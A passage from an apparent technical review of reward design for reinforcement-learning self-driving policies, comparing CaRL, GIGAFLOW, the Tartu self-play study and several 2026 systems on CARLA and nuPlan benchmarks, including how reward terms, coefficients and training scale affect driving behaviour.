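The Roach-trained cars may simply have needed more training. Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of learning. Because they kept the total at 10 million steps, the number of adjustments to the network fell from about 156,000 to about 39,000. By the end of training, the Roach-trained cars had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, which sounds more like slow learning than being permanently stuck. The CaRL-trained cars improved with the same reduced number of adjustments,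 so the reward clearly matters. But Roach's reward might also have worked with longer training at a mini-batch of 1,024, or with a higher learning rate, which engineers often use with larger mini-batches.

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) argues instead that PPO stops improving because the policy bounces around a local optimum when its updates are too large for the amount of noise in them. Running more simulations in parallel reduces the noise and the size of the updates. On a difficult robotics task, training with standard settings stopped improving before ten billion steps, while training with over a million parallel simulations kept improving up to a trillion.

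On this account, less noise should help, which fits CaRL's improvement but not Roach's collapse. The two explanations are compatible if less noise helps PPO move steadily towards whichever nearby behaviour earns more reward. Early in training, that behaviour is driving a little further under CaRL's reward, but it may be standing still under Roach's.

### Scaling to 300 million steps

Jaeger and colleagues trained the final CaRL policy on 128 copies of CARLA for 300 million steps, or almost a year of simulated driving. Training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. It used 30 times as many steps as a 10-million-step run but fewer than twice as many network updates, because each update averaged over a much larger mini-batch of 16,384 steps.

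| Planner | Type | Driving Score | Route Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77 |

CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. It still scored below PDM-Lite, which has the unusual advantage of receiving information from the simulator about which hazard is coming and having special rules for some hazards. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4.

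CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach, the paper's headline result, comes from several changes combined. Jaeger and colleagues report enough intermediate results to separate the effects of most of them.

| Change, added to those above it | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original settings | 22 |
| PPO settings from Atari research, and a different way of choosing the final action | 34 |
| CaRL's reward, with a mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
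| Fewer passes over the data, and changes to the network | 41 |
| A wider view, with the route shown only at junctions | 31 |
| 300 million steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

The change of reward, together with the mini-batch size that suits it, accounts for 4 of the 42 points. Better PPO settings, which are unrelated to the reward, account for 12, and the final increase in scale accounts for 33. These contributions are only a rough guide because they depend on the order of the changes. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) also points out that Driving Score is nonlinear because infraction penalties are multiplied together, so a gain from 34 to 38 may represent a different amount of improvement from a gain from 60 to 64.

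The 4 points probably understate the reward's importance, since the later scaling relied on a reward that works with large mini-batches. But the comparison lacks a run that trains with Roach's reward for 300 million steps. At 22 hours per 10 million steps, that run would take about four weeks per car with small mini-batches and one graphics processor. The results therefore show that CaRL's reward scales efficiently, but not how well Roach's would do with the same amount of driving.

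The step that lowered the score from 41 to 31 shows that a car's habits can come from its inputs as well as its reward. CaRL's reward lets the car choose its own lane, but the car kept following the exact line that a route planner had drawn on its map, even where the line changed lanes at a bad spot. It stopped only when Jaeger and colleagues hid the line outside junctions. Vehicle collisions fell, but the car now sometimes took wrong turns, and Route Completion dropped from 94% to 63%. More training recovered much of that loss, but the final policy still missed motorway exits. This was one of its two main failures, along with being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights.

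### The survival bonus on nuPlan

Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, for 500 million steps. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had already collected all its progress points had nothing left to lose by crashing, and the policies drove aggressively. The researchers therefore added a survival bonus:

r* = 0.4 × r + 0.6 × 100/150

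The car gets 0.4 points for every step it survives, or 60 points over a full 150-step scene, compared with only 40 for the route.

With this change, a car that stands still for the whole scene earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through earns about 50. The nuPlan version therefore ranks staying parked above a guaranteed crash, a test the CARLA version fails. However, it also rewards standing still, which the original design avoids. This causes less trouble in nuPlan, because each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit a car that stops.

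With the bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic on Val14, ahead of the best earlier purely learned planner (89.6 and 82.7) but just behind PDM, the rule-based planner (92.8 and 92.1). Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on an even mix of replayed and IDM traffic, the same two kinds the benchmark uses. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that a policy can learn the quirks of a traffic model like IDM. Their simple lane-following planner also beats CaRL on Val14. The scores show that the reward works in a second simulator, but they are weak evidence of how CaRL would handle less predictable drivers.

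A more elaborate reward did even better on nuPlan. Jaeger and colleagues took the factors for time to collision, speeding and comfort out of the product and added them to progress, using the weights in nuPlan's scoring formula. They also doubled the training to a billion steps. The score rose to 93.9 in non-reactive traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, higher than PDM in both.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Comfort rose from about 89 to 97 while the collision score barely changed, so the tuned car's driving was mostly smoother rather than safer. When Jaeger and colleagues tried this summed reward in CARLA, performance got worse. They attribute this to the same local optimum as with Roach's reward, since a stationary car gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and time to collision.

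This preliminary CARLA result is useful because the summed reward measures much the same things as CaRL's but combines them differently, whereas Roach's reward differs from CaRL's in many ways, including its terms, its rule-based target speed and its limits on leaving the route. The summed reward's failure in CARLA suggests that adding the terms causes the problem, however many there are. But Jaeger and colleagues mention the experiment only briefly and give no scores for it.

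### How simple the reward is

Jaeger and colleagues call CaRL's reward simple because it has one source of points. It also has five soft penalties, six events that end the episode and about twenty hand-picked numbers, counting each end of every comfort range separately. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) describe CaRL's reward as "heavily engineered" and based on rules. Their own reward has two terms, for staying close to a recorded human driver's position and speed, and the episode also ends after a crash or a large deviation. On Val14, a policy trained with this reward scored 90.4 in non-reactive traffic, about one point less than CaRL, and 86.5 in reactive traffic, about four points less.

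Both descriptions are reasonable, because they refer to different properties. But the reward involves trade-offs even with a single source of points. The near-miss factor of 0.5 and its duration of 500 steps act as a coefficient, because together they determine how much progress the car should give up to keep its distance. If the factor lasted 50 steps, the car would lose about 1.6 points for a near miss instead of 4.1.

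Some of the penalties may also have had little effect. CARLA has no human reference for comfort, so Jaeger and colleagues set wide limits that allow braking at up to 20 m/s², about twice the maximum for an ordinary car on a dry road. On nuPlan, the limit was about 4 m/s². They acknowledge that the CARLA policy might be uncomfortable in a real car, and the Driving Score wouldn't reflect that.

### Tests beyond the original comparison

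The evidence for the reversal between mini-batch sizes comes from one elaborate reward and one learning algorithm, PPO. PPO learns partly from long sums of rewards, which helps when the reward gives little guidance at each step. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that their reward would be harder to learn from with algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which rely more on step-by-step predictions, but they did not test any.

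Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, obtained a very different ranking when they ran the released CaRL policy on an older CARLA benchmark of 76 routes. CaRL's Driving Score was 58, against 75 for Roach, and it got stuck about twelve times as often per kilometre. But they retrained only Roach in their own set-up. CaRL had been trained with a different vehicle and a different version of CARLA, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. It therefore shows that the CaRL policy performs poorly in an unfamiliar set-up, but not which reward is better.

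Their own system is better evidence for elaborate rewards. It uses the same five-term reward as Roach, but its policy chooses an acceleration and a sideways position, which a separate planner turns into a smooth path. Trained for at most 10 million steps on a single graphics processor, it reached a Driving Score of 80, five points above Roach.

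## Many terms with randomised coefficients

CaRL avoids most trade-offs by having only one source of points. A designer can instead keep many terms and use *reward conditioning*. The simulator gives each car different coefficients during training, and the designer picks the final values after the network has learned to drive.

### How reward conditioning works

1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws coefficients for every car at random, from ranges that the designer has set. One car might lose 0.2 points for a collision and another 2.8.
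2. The simulator adds these numbers to the car's observation, alongside its speed and the shape of the road.
3. The simulator scores each car with its own coefficients, and PPO updates one shared network from the experience of all the cars.
4. For deployment, the engineer fixes the coefficients. Changing them later changes the driving style without any retraining.

The network needs the coefficients as input to adapt its driving to them. Let wᵢ be the coefficient of term i and Gᵢ the total of that term over a drive, so that the return is Σ wᵢGᵢ. Without the coefficients, the network would drive the same way whatever their values. Its average return would be Σ w̄ᵢE[Gᵢ], where w̄ᵢ is the average coefficient, so it would learn one driving style suited to the average. With the coefficients as input, it can wait for a larger gap when a collision loses 2.8 points than when it loses 0.2.

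In self-play, conditioning also makes the traffic more varied. Each car sees its own coefficients but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers who lose almost nothing by crashing. (BehaviorBench includes conditioned drivers too.)

### GIGAFLOW's reward

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied reward conditioning on a very large scale. They built GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which one network controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Its reward is the sum of ten terms, where α stands for each term's coefficient.

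| Term | Reward | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint, and for stopping or nearly stopping at the final goal | Car must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | −α for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | −α per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Penalty for facing or driving against the lane, tiny reward for lining up with it | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
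| Lane centre | About −α per second for each metre from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075; line up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Movement | +0.0025 per second when driving along the lane above 2.5 m/s | Fixed |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when stationary | Fixed |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic. It has twice as many terms as Roach's, and several of them guide how the car drives, so it is not simple in either of those senses. But it does not use a rule-based planner to compute a target speed, and its guidance terms are very small compared with the reward for reaching a waypoint.

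In the earlier example of the parked van, a plain lane-centring penalty made waiting the better choice. Under GIGAFLOW's reward, passing the van loses at most about 0.06 points, and reaching the next waypoint earns 1 point. A car that stays still on its preferred line earns at most about 0.25 points from the two lane terms over the longest episode, six minutes.

Conditioning does not remove the problem of impatience. GIGAFLOW's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If the rest of a drive is worth ten points, waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces that value by about 0.33 points, and waiting one minute reduces it by 1.8. The maximum red-light penalty is 1, so even a car with that penalty would do better by driving through the one-minute light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less. They found that the trained cars also waited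 at the much longer lights in the benchmarks, although the reward alone would not guarantee this.

### Scale and results

GIGAFLOW ran 38,400 worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days, these road users drove 1.6 billion km over one trillion steps, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving. The roads came from eight CARLA maps, which the team stretched and mirrored into 128 variants. To make the traffic less predictable, the simulator sometimes prevented up to 5% of road users from seeing other vehicles and made up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

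The trained network could drive in many styles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested 200 random sets of coefficients in nuPlan scenes to find which settings best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane mattered most, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal. For example, a car set to drive to the right of the lane centre chose the left lane, where it had more room. A car with a high lane-centring coefficient stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have brought more progress, so small guidance terms can affect decisions. The penalties for collisions, leaving the road and red lights were not among the six most influential settings, presumably because even a careless driver gains little by hitting something in an ordinary scene.

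With fixed coefficients and no training on nuPlan, the policy scored 93.8 on reactive Val14, while the best earlier planner in the comparison scored 92.2. On Longest6, an older and slower-moving version of the CARLA benchmark used for CaRL, its Driving Score was 92, against 83 for the best rule-based driver the team ran. It collided in 15 of the 1,118 Val14 scenes. The team watched all 15 and attributed none to bad driving by the policy. Nine began with invalid starting positions or sensor noise, pedestrians who did not react walked into the car in four, and other drivers ran red lights in two.

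The results on Waymax are less convincing. The benchmark's route information was not public, so the team used the end of the human driver's recorded path as a goal. Jaeger and colleagues object that this can reveal which lane the human chose.

In a separate test, the policy drove among copies of itself and averaged 3 million km between incidents. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would do among people, because the team had set every simulated driver to be cautious and removed the random variation in how the vehicles responded.

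### The attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use a self-play policy in a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's approach in the PufferDrive simulator, with a detailed map of Tartu containing 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks, one similar to GIGAFLOW's and the other a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their reward has eight terms, where C is the coefficient and v is the speed in m/s.

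| Term | Reward | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | +0.25 | Car must come within 1 to 3 m |
| Collision with a vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road border | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | −C for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Discomfort | −C per step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane centre | Small reward on a preferred line, penalty further away | 0.000025 to 0.0025; line up to 0.3 m off centre |
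| Lane direction | Tiny reward for lining up with the lane, penalty for facing against it | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Movement | +0.00025 per step when driving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Fixed |

A collision or a hit on the road border also ends the car's drive if the coefficient for it is at least 0.5.

The Tartu reward balances its terms differently from GIGAFLOW's. At 10 m/s, the most collision-averse Tartu car loses 2 points in a crash, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. The most collision-averse GIGAFLOW car loses 4 points, as much as it earns from four. If the collision coefficient is zero, a Tartu car loses nothing by crashing at that speed, while a GIGAFLOW car still loses 1 point because the speed part of its penalty is not randomised.

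The Tartu reward has no term for stop signs. The map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the team treated every such line as a yield line. They also believed that GIGAFLOW had no penalty for running stop signs, but its paper is inconsistent. The main text mentions one, but the detailed description of the reward mentions only red lights.

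On three CARLA benchmarks, the Transformer's Driving Scores were between 17 and 29, and GIGAFLOW's were between 92 and 99. The Transformer lost points mostly by running red lights and stop signs and by failing to finish its routes. The two policies had broadly similar numbers of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians.

### What the cars learned without a dedicated term

Sisask and colleagues built a set of test scenes on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the Transformer had picked up.

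In 128 scenes, the car had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the wrong lane only once, although no term in the reward is about turning lanes. It moved over early for about 90% of right turns, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn. A human driver would probably find that alarmingly late, but the reward has no term for changing lanes early.

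The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85%. But passing behind someone avoids a collision with little delay, so most of this yielding looks like collision avoidance rather than following a rule about crossings. The car also yielded much less often to people waiting at the kerb, who pose less risk of a collision.

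The car did not learn to stop at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to and drove on. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of these violations are to be expected from a reward that treats stop signs as yield signs, but the last 14% would be failures under either rule.

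The policy did not learn who has right of way at yield lines either. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. They never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had right of way. With the lines hidden, the cars behaved differently in only one of the 63 scenes, so the policy was apparently ignoring the lines.

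The reward explains this result well. Two cars avoid a crash whichever goes first, and no term favours the order that the law requires. Copies of one network can decide which car goes first from speed and position, because they all respond in the same way. A human on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait, and might not brake.

Relying on other cars to cooperate already caused trouble in CARLA. When the car pulled out to pass and met oncoming traffic, both sides sometimes braked and stayed where they were, because CARLA's cars did not make room.

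### Driving around the red line

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The car loses points for touching the line while it is red. But the line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the car can swerve into that lane and enter the junction on red without the red-light penalty.

With the coefficients used for testing, crossing the red line loses 1 point. If the lane-direction term treats the oncoming lane as the wrong way, each second there loses about 0.25 points, so a short detour through that lane loses much less. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA and found this detour in 16%.

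They attribute the other 84% to a difference in definitions. The car had usually crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which is legal in the Tartu simulator. CARLA also records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light changes. So a policy that obeyed the training rule perfectly would still lose points in CARLA, and more training on the same reward would not help.

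Closing the loophole requires changing the reward, and Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The designer would have to exempt cars that had entered legally, or the new term would penalise them for clearing the junction.

GIGAFLOW recorded very few red-light violations, even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, it modelled the lights and the penalty similarly. The difference in definitions can't account for this, because both policies were evaluated on the same CARLA tests. Even if only 16% of the Transformer's violations were counted, its rate would be at least ten times GIGAFLOW's. The published descriptions don't show whether GIGAFLOW's simulator differed in some detail that closed the gap or its policy learned not to use the gap.

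### What changing the coefficients did

Sisask and colleagues also checked whether cars with different coefficients really drove differently, using the last 10% of the Transformer's training.

Cars with a low coefficient for hitting the road border hit it more often, but above about 0.25 the coefficient made no further difference. The researchers suggest that a modest penalty is enough because a car has little to gain by hitting the border.

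Cars with low collision coefficients crashed more often. Pairs in which both coefficients were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car with a coefficient below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, compared with an expected 19% if the coefficient had no effect. When one car had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference, because even a car with a high collision penalty can't always avoid one that isn't trying to avoid crashes.

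The preferred lane position worked almost exactly as intended. Cars drove close to their assigned line, except when that line was near the maximum offset of 0.3 metres to one side, where the road edge may have left too little room.

For the benchmarks, the team set all the reward coefficients to their highest training values. This maximises the weight on lane position and direction as well as the safety penalties, a combination that would be unusual in training. With independent draws, only about one training car in ten thousand would have all four of the collision, border, red-light and comfort coefficients in the top tenth of their ranges. In its long self-play test, GIGAFLOW used the highest values for the three main safety penalties but middling ones for comfort and lane centring. It is unclear whether a different setting would have improved the Tartu scores.

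### Why the Tartu scores are so much lower

The low scores do not show that GIGAFLOW's reward is flawed, because the Tartu study differed in many other ways. Its networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the other network on 630, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that larger networks made little difference, but they did not test a larger network with as much experience as GIGAFLOW had.

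The maps also gave GIGAFLOW an advantage in CARLA, because it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's towns. The Tartu cars had not trained on those towns, and they sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns even though there was enough room. Sisask and colleagues suspect that these turns differed too much from those in Tartu.

The individual findings are more reliable than the scores. The researchers could watch a car drive around the end of a red line, and the definition of the penalty explains why that increased its reward. They also tested directly whether the policy used the yield lines, by hiding them. Neither finding depends on a comparison with GIGAFLOW.

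### Randomising trade-offs or removing them

GIGAFLOW handles trade-offs by training on a wide range of coefficients and leaving the final choice until later, whereas CaRL tries to avoid having any coefficients to choose. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that GIGAFLOW's method produces a strong driver, but suspect it needs more data because the network has to learn many driving styles instead of one. They point out that their best model scored nearly as well as GIGAFLOW on reactive Val14 with a thousandth of the samples.

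| Policy | Trade-offs in the reward | Training samples | Trained on nuPlan | Reactive Val14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Randomised | 1 trillion | No | 93.8 |
| CaRL, standard version | Mostly removed | 500 million | Yes | 90.6 |
| CaRL, best version | Fixed weights from nuPlan's score | 1 billion | Yes | 93.1 |

CaRL comes close to GIGAFLOW only in the version that adds its reward terms together, which brings trade-offs back. The standard version is three points behind GIGAFLOW, so the comparison doesn't show that removing trade-offs gives the same result with less data. It may show that a designer who knows the right weights can greatly reduce training by using them from the start.

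The sample counts are also hard to compare. GIGAFLOW's total includes one sample for each road user at each step, and Jaeger and colleagues doubt that a hundred cars in one scene provide as much information as a hundred separate scenes. At an average of about 75 road users per world, a trillion samples correspond to roughly 13 billion steps of the simulated worlds, which is 13 times CaRL's figure rather than a thousand times. GIGAFLOW also had to learn to drive vehicles of many sizes and to handle maps it had never seen, which would require more data under any reward.

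Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two methods need similar amounts of computing overall, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is so fast. They expect the difference in the number of samples to matter more for cars that learn from camera images, which are much slower to simulate. However, an engineer can make a GIGAFLOW car gentler by changing a few inputs, but has to retrain CaRL to change its balance between comfort and progress.

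### Three systems from 2026

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues at Applied Intuition (2026), in *TerraZero*, kept GIGAFLOW's style of reward but trained on real street layouts filled with construction sites, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy scored 94.19 on reactive Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW. On InterPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes to include rare situations such as an accident blocking the road, it scored 70.87, while the best earlier planner in their comparison scored 63.66.

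Wu and colleagues tested the same trained network on both benchmarks but set its coefficients separately for each. This shows a practical benefit of conditioning, and it also means the scores partly reflect how well the team chose the coefficients.

TerraZero addresses the gap that Sisask and colleagues found at stop signs. A car loses reward if it crosses the line without first staying below a set speed for a short time. Wu and colleagues show one example of the car obeying a stop sign. However, the nuPlan score, which InterPlan also uses, has no metric for stop signs and doesn't account for red lights, so the high scores don't measure how reliably the policy obeys either.

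A TerraZero policy trained only on maps of US cities drove on the left in Singapore. It matched recorded human driving there about as well as a policy whose training had included Singapore (0.747 against 0.748, where higher is better). Wu and colleagues credit the randomised training. The lane-direction term probably helped, because it rewards driving in the direction of the lane rather than on a particular side of the road.

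*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, gives each type of road user its own reward. Cars use GIGAFLOW's terms, but with a collision coefficient between 2 and 4 instead of 0 and 3, so no car has a collision penalty near zero. The penalty doubles if the car hits a pedestrian. Pedestrians have no lane terms and lose points for walking in the road away from a crossing. Cyclists get a small reward for staying near the edge.

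Chang and colleagues tested these rewards on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. Giving pedestrians and cyclists the car's reward lowered the overall score only from 0.721 to 0.714. Giving all three types of road user the same reward and the same way of moving lowered it to 0.686, so the separate rewards mattered more when combined with realistic movement.

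Chang and colleagues also trained two policies with the same car reward but different traffic. One was trained alongside pedestrians and cyclists who were also learning, and the other with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. On InterPlan's official set of 80 scenes, the first scored 67.5 and the second 54.2. On the full set of 335 scenes, the gap was smaller, 70.1 against 66.7. The same car reward can therefore produce noticeably different driving depending on the other road users in training. Chang and colleagues also warn that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the reward leaves them out, as happened in Tartu.

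*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses a reward closer to CaRL's. Its driving policy, DriveRL, trains in nuPlan scenes with this reward at each step:

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110)

Here h is the penalty for a serious event such as a crash, d is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six q factors are scores from 0 to 1 for safety, compliance with rules and comfort. As in CaRL, one very poor score can cancel the benefit of the other five.

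CaRL's CARLA reward multiplies the quality scores by progress, but this formula does not. A training drive lasts at most 110 steps, so a car with perfect quality scores collects 1 point over a full drive, whether or not it reaches the goal. If a stationary car can keep those scores high, only the goal bonus gives it a direct reason to move. The formula therefore resembles the nuPlan version of CaRL, which gives a bonus for surviving each step.

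DriveRL averaged 93.0 over three sets of nuPlan scenes, each in reactive and non-reactive traffic. The average rose to 93.6 when the car simulated several possible actions a short way ahead and switched from its usual action only if another scored clearly better. This search uses the training reward, so it can correct some of the policy's mistakes but would not correct bad behaviour that the reward scores highly.

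## Three-term rewards in self-play, and what more terms or human data add

GIGAFLOW's reward has ten terms, but self-play can also work with three: a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for colliding and a penalty for leaving the road. It has no terms for lanes, speed, comfort or giving way, so if the cars learn to yield, it is because yielding helps them reach the goal without colliding.

### Ten thousand unseen scenes

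*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* used this reward in GPUDrive. A car earns 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal, and the simulator then removes it. It loses 0.5 points for each collision or departure from the road (not 0.75, as in the earlier example). The goal is where the recording of the human driver ended, and each scene lasts nine seconds. One network with only about 50,000 parameters drove all the cars, and training took a day on one graphics processor.

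On 10,000 scenes not used in training, 99.8% of cars reached their goals, 0.4% collided and 0.3% left the road. These figures overstate performance because many cars started right next to their goals and only had to stay put. Among the other cars, 99.2% reached their goals, 1.8% collided and 0.6% left the road. About 9% of the scenes contained at least one failure, and the researchers estimated the crash rate at roughly one per thirty minutes of driving.

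A reward this sparse taught cars very little in the CARLA lane-following tests described earlier. It works here because the scenes are small enough that a car acting at random sometimes reaches its goal. But early in training, cars hit the road edge far more often than they reach the goal, and the researchers warn that the penalties can then teach them to stay still. They recommend encouraging more random exploration, and another option is to remove a car when it crashes without penalizing it.

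The reward may also explain some of the remaining crashes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned 69 steps (about seven seconds) from now is worth half a point now, which is also the penalty for a collision. If a car can reach its goal in time only by hitting something, the collision therefore raises its return as long as the car arrives within about seven seconds. The researchers found that cars with distant goals collided and drove off the road more often, as they tried to squeeze past others before time ran out.

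Other failures came from a lack of practice. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, so that the cars had to turn round, only 54% of the cars reached their goals. After 15 minutes of extra training on those scenes, with no new reward terms, all of them did. The three-term reward was therefore enough to teach the manoeuvre, but the cars were tested on the scenes they had trained on, so the result doesn't show that they could turn round elsewhere.

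### Adding terms in the same simulator

Distelzweig and colleagues trained two policies in PufferDrive with the same network design, for 100 billion steps each. One used a simple three-term reward, and the other used a complex reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's.

| Event or behaviour | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Collision | −(0.5 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | −(3 + 0.1 × speed in m/s) |
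| Leaving the road | −0.5 | −3 |
| Discomfort | None | −0.05 per step for each limit exceeded |
| Lane direction | None | Coefficient of 0.025 |
| Lane centre | None | Coefficient of 0.0038 |
| Reversing | None | −0.005 per second |
| Moving along the lane | None | +0.0025 per second |
| Time | None | −0.000025 per second |

Most of the added terms are tiny, but the comfort term is large. A car that brakes harder than 3 m/s² for two seconds loses 1 point, the same amount it would gain by reaching its goal.

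Most of the published results are for the simple reward. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy trained with it on 1,000 interactive scenes, selected for crossing paths and dense traffic, and on 1,000 random ones. The table compares this policy with PDM, the rule-based planner, when IDM controls the other vehicles. The last three columns are scores out of 100.

| Scenes and planner | Overall score | At-fault collisions | Goal reached | Comfort | Lane direction | Lane centring |
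|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, three-term policy | 47 | 4.0% | 80% | 28 | 66 | 65 |
| Interactive, PDM | 24 | 1.7% | 25% | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Random, three-term policy | 59 | 1.4% | 92% | 26 | 76 | 64 |
| Random, PDM | 64 | 1.2% | 68% | 89 | 93 | 93 |

PDM can't change lanes, and it tends to wait when other cars are in the way. In interactive scenes, the three-term policy scores higher because it arrives three times as often, even though it does worse on every measure of driving manner. In random scenes, PDM arrives often enough that its better driving manner gives it the higher score. The same pattern held for all eight kinds of traffic in the benchmark.

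On nuPlan's routine scenes, the three-term policy scored 67, against 92 for PDM and 90.6 for CaRL. The comfort gap described earlier (39 against 95) explains only part of the difference. The policy also kept a safe time to collision in only 63% of scenes, against 94% for PDM, as one would expect from a reward that treats a near miss the same as passing at a safe distance. On InterPlan's unusual scenes, the policy and PDM had almost equal overall scores (42.1 and 41.7), although the policy scored only 11 for comfort and 61 for driving in the right direction.

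More reward terms should improve the manner of driving, and there is some evidence that they do. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a third policy with the complex reward and randomised coefficients, then set it to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. These drivers scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on the Waymo measure of realism, compared with 0.64 for the three-term policy. Recorded human driving scores 0.80, SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic, scores 0.74, and the simple rules of IDM score 0.67. The gain from the extra terms was therefore modest, and it may be partly due to the randomised coefficients. The drivers trained with the complex reward were also further from the recorded cars' positions in interactive scenes, by 7 to 10 metres on average, compared with 6.5 metres for the three-term policy.

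Heavier guidance did not always make driving safer either. The cautious drivers had the same collision coefficient as the normal ones but larger coefficients for comfort and lane position, and they had to reach the goal at a lower speed. In IDM traffic, they collided slightly more often than the normal ones. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic causes conflicts that a more decisive driver would avoid.

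### Crashes with unfamiliar drivers

The three-term policy was very safe among its own copies and much less safe among other drivers. These are its at-fault collision rates in the interactive scenes:

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| Its own copies | 0.5% |
| Conditioned policy, aggressive | 0.9% |
| Conditioned policy, normal | 3.4% |
| IDM | 4.0% |
| SMART | 4.6% |
| Conditioned policy, cautious | 5.9% |
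| Replayed human driving | 21.2% |

Of the three conditioned styles, the aggressive drivers had the reward closest to the simple one, with a collision coefficient of 0.2 and no comfort penalty, which may explain why the policy coped best with them. Replayed traffic is a harsher test than the others, since replayed cars never brake or make room for the policy's car. PDM caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes, but it reached its goal in only 21% of them.

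More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested both fixed-reward policies at intervals during training, up to 100 billion steps. The simple-reward policy's collision rate stayed about ten times as high against IDM as against its own copies, with no steady improvement. The complex-reward policy showed the same pattern with a larger gap.

The experiment can't show that extra terms make a policy worse at driving among unfamiliar drivers, because the complex reward also has a collision coefficient and an off-road penalty six times as large. A crash at 10 m/s loses 4 points under the complex reward and 1.5 under the simple one. Perhaps, though this is only a guess, cars that all avoid collisions more strongly in training learn to rely on each other to give way, which would be dangerous among drivers who don't. Training a policy on a three-term reward with the larger penalties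 would separate the two changes, but Distelzweig and colleagues did not do this.

The results show that adding terms for comfort and lane position did not solve the problem. A car in self-play learns about other drivers from copies of itself, and neither reward gave it practice with drivers who behave differently. GIGAFLOW addresses this by randomising the reward coefficients, but it needs much longer training.

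### Checking manner while the car drives

Distelzweig and colleagues also tried keeping the three-term reward and applying the missing criteria later. In their hybrid planner, PDM generates 15 ways of following the lane. If all 15 fail PDM's scoring, the planner takes the eight actions to which the three-term policy assigns the highest probability. It simulates each for one second, scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and lane position, and picks the best.

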